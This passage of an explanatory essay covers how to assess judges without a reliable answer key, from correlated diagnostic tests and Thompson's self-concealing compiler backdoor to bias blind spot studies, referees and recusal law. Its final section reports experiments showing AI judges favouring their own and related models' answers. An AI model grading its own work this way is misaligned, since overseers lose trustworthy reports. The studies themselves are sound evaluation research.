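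The calculation also often works for people who label data. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) estimated labellers' abilities from their answers alone and compared these estimates with ones based on an answer key. The two sets agreed well on all but one dataset.

### When all the judges share a bias

Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three found none in 1,513 of the men, and all three found it in 34. According to the calculation, about 5% of the men had the condition, and the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases. The second radiologist looks the least skilful, but the results would also fit if the first and third tended to make the same mistakes, because each would then make the other seem more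 accurate.

A shared bias can distort the scores of all three judges at once. Take the judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and suppose that in a fifth of the cases something misleads them all into the same wrong answer. In the remaining cases they are as accurate as before, and their errors there are still independent. Their agreement rates rise from 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696, because they always agree on the misleading cases. The three-judge calculation now gives these results:

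| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Calculated accuracy | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The shared mistakes made every judge worse, yet each now gets a higher score than before.

More cases of the same kind would make the agreement rates more precise but wouldn't correct the scores. If the truth about the misleading fifth of the cases were reversed and the judges gave the same verdicts, they would be right about those cases, and the first judge's accuracy would be 0.92 rather than 0.72. Any estimate of accuracy that uses only the verdicts would be the same in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one.

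*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) therefore concludes that the three-test estimates "clearly have no basis" when the errors aren't independent. It advises justifying assumptions about independence partly from biological knowledge of how each test works. For instance, an X-ray and a blood test are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### Whether more judges would help

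A fourth judge lets us test for independence. Four judges can produce sixteen patterns of verdicts, which give more numbers than we need to estimate the nine unknowns, and the extra numbers can reveal a poor fit, but the test is weak. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million sets of results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the sets. They identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the other two 50% to 65% of the time. This is probably because two tests that often agree look accurate, so the calculation gives more weight to their shared verdicts and misjudges the other tests.

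Even a perfect check for independence couldn't reveal which of the two worlds we are in. It might show that the judges agree on some cases more often than independent judges would, but those cases might be so easy that everyone gets them right, or so misleading that everyone gets them wrong.

Statisticians have tried to describe the dependence between judges and correct for it. A 2004 paper by Dodd and Albert, summarised in the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, found that the estimated error rates depend heavily on the description chosen, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the results which description is right. A study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, reports that telling which is right is usually very difficult even with ten tests, which is more than a patient is likely to be given (*Latent Class Analysis*).

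The same problem affects AI judges, whose errors often coincide, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. If every AI judge prefers long answers, for example, both length and quality will affect all their scores. *CARE* (2026) shows that a calculation that assumes only one common factor can then be biased. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), a method that assumes the judges are independent remains inferior however many judges we add, because it counts repeated mistakes as separate evidence.

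### Three metal plates

In some trades, people have managed to check things against one another without a reliable standard to start from. Toolmakers use a flat metal plate to check whether other surfaces are flat, but the makers of the first such plate had nothing flat to check it against. Grinding two plates together isn't enough, because they can fit perfectly even if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow.

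The solution, which the English engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted in the nineteenth century, is to work three plates against each other in pairs until every pair fits. If plate A is domed, B and C must both be hollow to fit it, but two hollow plates don't fit each other. All three pairs can fit only if all three plates are flat. Toolmakers also turn the plates between rounds, because certain twisted shapes could otherwise fit. The method assumes that the plates are stiff and that heat doesn't warp them.

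Three plates succeed where three judges fail because plates with the same fault don't fit together, while judges with the same fault agree. But we can sometimes compare verdicts in a way that exposes a shared fault. Suppose we suspect that all referees favour the home side. We could give a referee written descriptions of 100 disputed tackles, and later the same descriptions with the home and away teams exchanged. If he changes his verdict on 30 of them, at least 30 of his 200 verdicts are wrong, because whether a tackle is a foul doesn't depend on which team commits it. His accuracy on these descriptions is therefore at most 85%, and we can establish this even if every other referee has the same bias. However, we have to suspect the bias and know what to exchange. This test would miss a shared belief that tall players foul more often.

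### A compiler that hides its own fault

A *compiler* is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, so people usually compile a new version with an older one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could exploit this. A compromised compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks users' logins. Whenever it compiles a new compiler, it adds the code for both tricks. The attacker can then remove every trace from the source code, so anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong. Recompiling that source code with the compromised compiler will still produce another compromised compiler.

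David Wheeler later developed a way to catch this, using a second compiler of separate origin.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its machine code will probably look different from the suspect's, but it should do the same job.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

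If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two results should be identical, because both come from compilers that follow the same instructions. Any difference needs an explanation.

The second compiler can be slow or have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The check also assumes that compiling the same code twice gives the same result. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code to make sure it is harmless.

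### Cases with planted answers

Companies that pay many people to label data often mix in a few items whose correct labels they already know. This can expose even a bias that all the labellers share. Suppose we draw 100 cases at random from the example of the three judges and reliably establish the right answers. The first judge will get about 72 right instead of the 91 we calculated, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be bad luck. Dodd and Albert found that knowing the answers to even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

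Planted cases can also help us to correct a judge's other verdicts. Suppose they show that an AI judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It then grades a large batch from a new system and passes 72%. If a proportion *r* of the answers are right, then

0.72 = 0.9*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*),

which gives *r* = 0.7. So the system was right 70% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting AI judges' scores in this general way, with human verdicts as the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* likewise combines a small set of cases that an expert has labelled with a much larger set that only the AI judge has seen.

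The correction depends on the AI judge making errors at the same rates in the new batch as in the planted cases. If the new system's mistakes are more persuasive and the judge passes 60% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, the same 72% pass rate means only 40% of the answers were right. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates for one AI agent do not in general carry over to another, and recommends checking a random sample of the new agent's cases as well.

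Planted cases also fail if the judge recognises them and takes more care over them. If they are all clear cases, they won't reveal a bias that affects only close ones. They also won't reveal a bias that the judge shares with the experts who supplied the answers.

### Predictions that events settle

Some judgments can be checked against events instead of an expert's answers. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days should see rain on about 70 of them. If it rains on only 40, the forecaster is overestimating the chance of rain, even if every other forecaster agrees. The rain gauge is an outside check because its errors don't depend on the forecasters' training or opinions.

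Some judges who don't normally make predictions can be asked to. A reviewer of scientific papers, for example, could predict which results other laboratories will be able to repeat. A good record would be some evidence that the reviewer's verdicts on other papers are sound too, but only if the same skills and biases affect both the predictions and the verdicts. A reviewer may be good at spotting weak experiments and still be unfair to unfashionable theories.

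Predictions can take years to check, and the judge's own verdict may determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank can check a loan officer's predictions about the people he approved by seeing who repays. But if he wrongly turns down everyone from one part of town, none of them can prove him wrong by repaying a loan. To discover the mistake, the bank would have to lend to some of the people he rejected.

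## Experiments and field evidence on human judges and their checkers

Banks seldom test a loan officer's fairness by lending to applicants he has rejected. Asking him is much cheaper. Psychologists have studied how people answer when asked about their own bias, and economists and lawyers have studied what happens when someone else checks for it.

### Less biased than the average traveller

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, told 24 Stanford students about eight well-known biases, including the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. They called each bias an "effect" or "tendency" to avoid sounding accusing. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might really be more careful than most Americans, so the next year the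 researchers asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80. Travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport also thought themselves less biased than the other travellers there.

Any one of these people may have been right. To show that some were wrong, the researchers asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how their ratings would compare with the most objective measures available. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and a few said they had been too modest.

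If the 91 were typical Stanford students, only about 46 of them could be in the better half. At least 33 of the 79 were therefore mistaken, and at least 14 of those denied it. As with two judges who disagree, we can tell from these numbers that some people erred, but not which ones.

In a third study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the "successful" student thought the test was more valid than the "failing" student did. Each student in those pairs then saw both scores and both opinions of the test. On a 7-point scale, they rated the influence of their partner's score on the partner's opinion at 4.30, and the influence of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57. Nearly all of this difference came from the successful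 students, who thought the failing students were making excuses. This study is the weakest of the three because it had so few pairs and found no clear difference on a second question about "self-protective" opinions.

The basic finding has held up well. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The gap between self and others was about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which is large for psychology.

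### Whether clever people do better

In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether people with greater cognitive ability are better at noticing their own biases. In their main study, they asked 482 undergraduates how prone they and other people were to errors of reasoning, such as judging a decision by its outcome. The students thought themselves less prone to these errors than other people, and those who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots.

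According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), the students' performance on the bias problems was generally unrelated to the size of their blind spots, so accurate self-assessment doesn't seem to explain the abler students' blind spots. The *New Yorker* reported the study of these students under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", and a LessWrong post, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, pointed out the mistake. Abler people are less prone to most of the reasoning errors that psychologists study, but they don't seem to be better at seeing the errors they still make.

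In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) measured the effect with a 14-item test, in which each item describes a bias. People rate how susceptible they and the average American are to each bias on 7-point scales, and their score is the average American's rating minus their own. Among 661 American respondents, the average score was 1.48, and 85% had a clear blind spot. Only one person clearly rated themselves as more susceptible than the average American. Scores were unrelated to performance on six tests of decision-making, so people who claim to be unusually unbiased don't appear to be better or worse decision-makers than anyone else. The study also didn't reproduce the link with intelligence that West and his colleagues found, as scores had no clear relation to verbal ability and fell very slightly as mathematical ability rose.

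A large blind spot seems to make people harder to correct. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects, showed them a guess attributed to another participant, and let them revise. A person who treated the other participant as an equal, as Elga recommends, would move halfway toward the other guess. People with small blind spots moved 22% of the way on average, and people with large ones moved 16%. Both groups were stubborn, and the difference between them was modest.

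In another experiment, 297 people read either a short lesson or an unrelated article. The lesson warned against explaining behaviour by personality when the situation would explain it, such as by deciding that someone trembling before a first bungee jump is an anxious person. The lesson reduced this error for most people but had no detectable effect on those with scores above 2.55.

### Looking for bias where it doesn't show

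*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main explanations for the blind spot, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. One is that people check themselves for bias by introspection. A manager who wonders whether she marked a candidate down for being a woman searches her memory for a hostile thought and doesn't find one. Most biases work without producing such thoughts, so this is weak evidence that she was fair. She can't search her colleague's thoughts, so she judges him by the people he hires, which is better evidence.

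The other explanation is that people assume they see the facts directly. Someone who thinks they simply saw a foul will conclude that anyone who denies it either saw the tackle poorly or is biased.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested the first explanation in 2007 by asking people how they had arrived at their ratings. People judging themselves relied more on looking for suspicious thoughts and motives, while people judging others relied more on how people generally behave. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close for faults that people can't help noticing in themselves. It did in the original study, where students rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take. In the larger replication, people did rate themselves better on these faults too, though by much less than on the biases, which suggests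 that vanity plays some part.

Mandel and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the questionnaires. People first read that psychologists have found a bias to be common, and then rate how biased the average person is. A cooperative reader will answer "fairly" because of that introduction, which gives no information about the reader's own bias. In an experiment with 653 Canadians and Americans, 74% rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, while 50% rated themselves above it. Ratings of oneself also varied more from person to person, as one would expect if the introduction guided only the ratings of the average person. They conclude that this explanation accounted for the results of their experiments better than the introspection account did.

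They may be right about the size of the gap in questionnaires, but their account would less easily explain why students who had just overrated themselves refused to say so when directly invited to. Their paper also mentions surveys of forensic experts, who see bias as a problem among other experts but find much less of it in their own work.

### Feeling objective

In *"I think it, therefore it's true"* (2007), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether confidence in one's objectivity changes decisions. Some participants agreed or disagreed with statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective" before choosing whom to hire for a stereotypically male job. Those who had affirmed their objectivity discriminated more against women, particularly if they already held stereotyped beliefs. Uhlmann and Cohen argue that a person who feels objective trusts whatever comes to mind,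 which may include stereotypes.

The evidence since then is mixed. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* reports no significant effects when one of the experiments was repeated with male students in Japan. But Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, found something similar for age. Their 1,590 participants used a 6-point scale to rate an applicant for a marketing job at a trendy company. He was 31 in some versions and 54 in others, with the same qualifications.

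| Before the decision, participants | Applicant aged 31 | Applicant aged 54 |
|---|---|---|
| considered statements that they are objective | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| considered statements that they can be biased | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| considered neither | 4.00 | 4.07 |

The second row is surprising because Lindner and colleagues had hoped that admitting to bias would make people more careful. Most participants wouldn't admit to it, even in very mild statements such as that their judgments are "occasionally influenced by my own preconceptions". Only 47% agreed even slightly, while 96% of those asked agreed that they were objective. Denying bias may have had the same effect as claiming to be objective.

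Some participants also read a reminder that the law forbids age discrimination. The reminder raised the ratings of both applicants but did not change the gap between them. It also led participants to say that age had mattered less in their decisions and expertise more. An employer who relied on these explanations would have concluded that the reminder worked.

The differences in the table are small, and most of the participants weren't hiring managers. Still, the researchers found the bias only because they changed the applicant's age at random and compared hundreds of answers. Nobody could have found it by questioning any one participant.

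### Arbitrators and the side that appointed them

People who can't find their own biases can hand the decision to somebody with no stake in it, but Pronin and colleagues expect each side to dismiss a neutral verdict as biased against it. They recommend using third parties only to help the two sides look for common ground. They cite a 1985 study in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Arab side watched the same television reports on a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports were slanted against its own side.

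International arbitration often addresses this problem by letting each side appoint a judge. When a foreign investor sues a government, the case usually goes to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the third, who presides, is chosen jointly or by an outside body. This gives each side at least one arbitrator it trusts, but critics object that this arbitrator favours the side that made the appointment. The lawyer Albert Jan van den Berg looked at 34 dissenting opinions in investment cases and found that nearly all came from the arbitrator appointed by the losing party.

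That pattern has two possible causes. Arbitrators may favor whoever appointed them, or the parties may pick people who already agree with them. An investor's lawyers will look for someone with a record of ruling for investors, and that person might vote the same way even if the government had appointed them. It is hard to tell the two causes apart from case records because nobody appoints arbitrators at random.

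Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev tested whether arbitrators favour the side that appoints them in an experiment reported in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017). They asked some 250 arbitration professionals to imagine sitting on the tribunal in an invented dispute and to say how they would rule on part of it. They randomly assigned which side had supposedly appointed each person, so any difference between the groups' rulings had to come from the appointment. The professionals tended to favour the side that had appointed them.

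This happened although no real party was paying them or could appoint them again. Real fees might strengthen the effect, but real arbitrators have to defend their views to two colleagues, which might weaken it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in practice. Puig has argued elsewhere for hiding from arbitrators which side chose them. That would remove a bias towards the appointing side, but a party could still choose someone who already agreed with it.

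When two arbitrators favor opposite sides, the third often decides the case. The parties then depend on a single judge whose impartiality they have to take on trust, as they would have without the other two.

### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

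*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system, and the researchers made several changes at once in the other.

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say in the choice.
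- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool instead of letting the plants pay them.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings at the same plants soon afterwards.

In the second year they also began to pay auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system.

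We can credit this improvement only to the whole package of changes, because every plant in the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, pooled payment and repeat readings. The repeat readings might have been enough by themselves, or they might have achieved little while plants could still dismiss an honest auditor. The reward for accuracy began later, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect. That evidence is weaker because auditors had also had longer to get used to the other changes. Separating the effects properly would require a trial in which different plants got different combinations of the changes.

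Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is evidence against another explanation, that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. It also suggests that impartiality is not a fixed quality of the judge.

The researchers didn't need a further layer of inspectors to learn that 7% was badly wrong. The people who repeated the readings could also have lied or used faulty instruments, but they didn't depend on the plants for their income, which was the specific reason to doubt the original auditors. A plant that wanted to bribe them would also have had to find out which readings they were going to repeat.

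In 2015 the regulator changed its rules so that auditors would be assigned at random.

### Basketball referees and the race of the players

Gujarat's inspectors could repeat a reading, but a referee's call in a basketball game can't be measured again. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers tested referees in the American National Basketball Association (NBA) without deciding whether any particular call was right. Their paper, *Racial Discrimination among NBA Referees* (2010), used 13 seasons of game statistics, from 1991 to 2004.

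The league assigns three referees to each game without considering the players' race. The invented figures below show the average number of fouls called in a full game's playing time.

| | White players | Black players |
|---|---|---|
| White referees | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Black referees | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Both groups of referees call more fouls on white players than on black players, but this isn't proof of bias, because white players might play different positions or foul more. Black referees may call more fouls overall just because they are stricter. Neither difference can explain why the gap between white and black players is 0.6 fouls under white referees and 0.8 under black referees. If both groups of referees treated race as irrelevant, the gap should be about the same.

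Price and Wolfers found a difference of this kind in the real data. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that players received up to 4% fewer fouls when the referees were of their own race. Basketball games are often close, and the effect was large enough to change some results.

The comparison doesn't show which referees are at fault. White referees might be too hard on black players, black referees might be too hard on white players, or both groups might be too lenient towards players of their own race. To find out, someone would need a separate record of which calls were correct, such as an independent review of film from thousands of games.

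The league disputed the finding when the *New York Times* reported it in May 2007. Its own consultants had examined calls from late 2004 to early 2007 and found no racial bias. The league's data were more detailed, because they identified which of the three referees made each call, while Price and Wolfers knew only who was on the court. But the league's data covered less than three seasons. A short study can easily miss an effect of 4%, and failing to find a bias is good evidence against it only if the study would probably have detected it. The league also had an obvious interest in the answer, which is a reason to examine its study closely but not a flaw in the statistics. Price and Wolfers had an interest too, because they had a striking result to publish.

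Later data supported the economists' finding. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers found that the bias persisted in the seasons between the end of the original data and the newspaper report, which overlap with those the league's consultants had studied. The bias disappeared in the seasons after the report.

League officials told Pope and his co-authors that the league hadn't discussed the study with its referees or changed how it trained or rewarded them. The researchers therefore think the referees heard about their bias in the news and corrected it themselves. This is plausible, but all the referees heard the news at once, so there is no comparison group. That same summer, the referee Tim Donaghy admitted betting on games, and all NBA referees came under much closer scrutiny. They may have become more careful because they knew about the bias or because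 they knew their calls were being monitored.

In either case, the change depended on someone else's statistics. A referee could have examined his own motives after every game for 13 years without discovering a difference of one foul in twenty-five. The referees also learned from the newspaper report which calls were affected and in which direction. This was more useful than the general idea that they might be biased, which was all the participants in Lindner and colleagues' experiment had considered.

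### Judges who rule on their own removal

Courts have dealt with doubts about judges for much longer than social scientists have, and they can't wait years for data. Their oldest safeguard is the rule that nobody may be a judge in their own cause. The English judge Edward Coke relied on it in 1610, when he objected that London's College of Physicians could fine unlicensed doctors and keep half the money.

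The rule is hard to apply when someone accuses a judge of breaking it. In American federal courts, a judge must withdraw from a case if people could reasonably question her impartiality, but the request usually goes first to the judge herself. A higher court can correct her if she wrongly stays. No court is above the Supreme Court, and under the code of conduct that the justices adopted in 2023, each justice decides alone whether to withdraw, without review. In 2004 an environmental group asked Justice Antonin Scalia to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney because the two had recently gone duck hunting together. Scalia refused and gave his reasons in a 21-page explanation.

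In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a judge should have withdrawn from a case, even though it accepted that he had honestly examined his motives and found no bias. A West Virginia jury had ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million to a smaller rival. While Massey prepared to appeal, its chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect a new judge, Brent Benjamin, to the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to step aside and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the award. The Supreme Court asked whether a judge in his position would probably be biased, which outsiders can assess without knowing his thoughts. Roughly the same approach follows from Pronin's account of introspection.

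The ruling didn't establish that Benjamin was biased. When the state court reheard the case without him, Massey won again, four votes to one.

In 1998 five law lords, sitting as Britain's highest court, decided by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, who was in the majority, chaired a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Five other law lords set aside the decision because of this link, without suggesting that he had actually been biased. Judges of the same court were able to check the decision because they didn't share his connection to Amnesty.

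Sometimes every available judge has a stake in the case. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over their own pay, and the result would affect every federal judge in the country. The Supreme Court applied an old exception called the rule of necessity, which allows judges to decide a case they have a stake in when it would otherwise go unheard. The judges won on two of the four years in dispute.

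The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that such exceptions are more common than lawyers like to admit, and often justified. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), whose title is Latin for "against the rule that no one should judge their own cause", he points out that the US Congress sets its members' salaries and that each house rules on disputed elections to its own seats. An outsider who set the salaries of Congress would gain power over it. Outsiders may also know less, or care less about getting the decision right. Vermeule treats impartiality as one good among several, and thinks a constitution may give up some of it to get more of the others.

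This seems right about how to design institutions, but it doesn't make the interested judge any less biased. Where Congress does judge its own cause, other rules limit the damage. For example, a pay rise for its members can't take effect until after the next House election.

### Final and wrong

Law also stops the series by limiting appeals. In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), the Supreme Court considered when federal courts may re-examine state prisoners' convictions. Justice Robert Jackson warned his colleagues not to assume that they were wiser than the state judges they overruled. He described the Court as "infallible only because we are final", and wrote that a higher court, if one existed, would reverse many of the justices' own reversals.

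The last court is last because the law makes it so. Jackson didn't claim that it stands outside the dispute or sees it more clearly. People need to know whether a prisoner stays in prison and who owns a house, and they can't know that if every ruling can be appealed. A rule about who decides last settles the case even if the losers still think the court was biased, and even if they are right.

In 1985 a Maryland jury convicted Kirk Bloodsworth of murdering a nine-year-old girl, after five witnesses placed him with her or near the scene. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the prosecution had withheld evidence, but a second jury also convicted him. The courts then treated his guilt as settled. In 1993 a laboratory found that DNA from a stain on the girl's clothing wasn't his, and he went free after almost nine years in prison. A decade later the same DNA led the police to another man,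 who pleaded guilty.

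## Experiments on whether AI judges favour their own work

Researchers can come very close to retrying a case before the same AI judge with one piece of evidence left out, which was impossible with a jury that tried Kirk Bloodsworth. They have used this control mostly to test for self-preference, in which a model overrates its own answers, and family preference, in which it overrates answers from models of the same developer or line.

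### The judge may have written the best answer

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models compare summaries of news articles, including some the models had written themselves. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and the preference tended to be stronger in models that were better at telling their own summaries from other models'. This suggested that the models favoured their own work because they recognised it.

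A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Qwen 3.8 27B, a much weaker model, ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, which was still higher than the other judges placed them.

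To tell whether a judge prefers its own answers because it is biased or because they are better, researchers need to know how good each answer is without relying on that judge. They can use an answer key for some questions, but have to rely on other judges for the rest.

### Who decides that two answers are equally good

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by using only pairs of equally good answers. They collected 2,000 answers from 20 models and had two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each one out of ten. They counted two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one, whichever came first. For comparison, they measured how often it chose a designated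 answer when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for the designated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42% for the designated answers.

These results depend on how accurately the two scoring models rate answers. If both undervalue the way LongCat writes, its answers are better than their supposed equals, and LongCat is right to choose them. Claude's apparent bias against its own answers could likewise be accurate judgement if both models overvalue its style. The two models' scores also differed by about half a point on average, twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal.

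Yang and colleagues saw the difficulty and asked three human experts to sort 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups and the models' scores agreed on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable because the researchers had picked close cases. But this repeats the regress of judges, because the test of the other twenty models relies on two models, the check on those two relies on three people, and the people didn't always agree with one another.

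Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without a separate arbiter in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models that can process images each wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, and each model then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was, then compared its scores for its own captions with the whole group's scores for them. All twelve judges scored their own captions higher than the group did. Some also favoured related models, perhaps because those models share components and training material. This method gives no single model special authority, but it treats the group's average scores as neutral.

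### Eight models answer doctors' questions

Ansari and colleagues also used the other judges as the baseline. They took 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical platform, and gave them to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen line. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers to each one from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

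For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven judges. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing well does not by itself make a model look biased towards its own work. The results below are converted into average ranks, where 1 is the best.

| Author of the answer | Placed by its author | Placed by the other seven | Difference |
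|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did. Any one judge may have been right about its own answers. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers may deserve second place, and the other seven judges may have underrated them.

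But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly. The places in a ranking of eight average 4.5, so if they had, the places they gave their own answers would also average 4.5, whatever the correct ranking was. The actual average was 3.4. Like the Stanford students who nearly all rated themselves better than average, at least some of these models overrated themselves, though the figures don't identify which. If several answers to a question were about equally good, this would do little harm, but the judges still favoured their own.

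Ansari and colleagues tested whether the judges were rewarding answers that happened to suit the five grading criteria, such as completeness and quality of sources. When they removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, the average difference was 1.26 places, much as before. They also tested whether names matter by labelling every answer to 200 questions with the model that wrote it. The difference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names from a judge does very little to prevent self-preference.

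Scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it marks all answers strictly, but its own less so.

The models also ranked simulated consultations with patients. Judges ranked their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than outsiders did, depending on the length of the conversation. The preference therefore appears in both formats, though its size varies. In both, each model produced only one answer per case and judged it once, so the study can't show how much the results would change on a repeat run.

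Ansari and colleagues published before doctors had finished reviewing the answers. The doctors' review could show which judges overrated themselves and whether the error matters to patients. Until it is finished, the rankings compare the judges only with one another.

### Separating a family's merit from its judge's favour

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, four families of open-weight models. A judge from each family compared pairs of texts from different families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own text.

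The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's texts won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family | Its texts, by its own judge | Other families' texts, by that judge | Its texts, by the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The simplest measure of favouritism is how much better a judge treats its own family than the others, which is the difference between the first two columns. This difference closely tracks how well each family does in general, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased (16 points) and the Yi judge look fair (slightly below zero), but the other judges also ranked Qwen's texts highest and Yi's lowest.

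An equation shows what goes wrong. Write the share of wins that a judge gives a family as

share = 0.5 + *a* + *b* + *g*.

Here *a* is the judge's general generosity, *b* is how well the family does with all the judges, and *g* is whatever this judge gives this family beyond *a* and *b*. Statisticians call *g* the interaction, and favouritism should appear there. In this design *a* is zero, because each comparison has exactly one win, so no judge can be generous to everyone.

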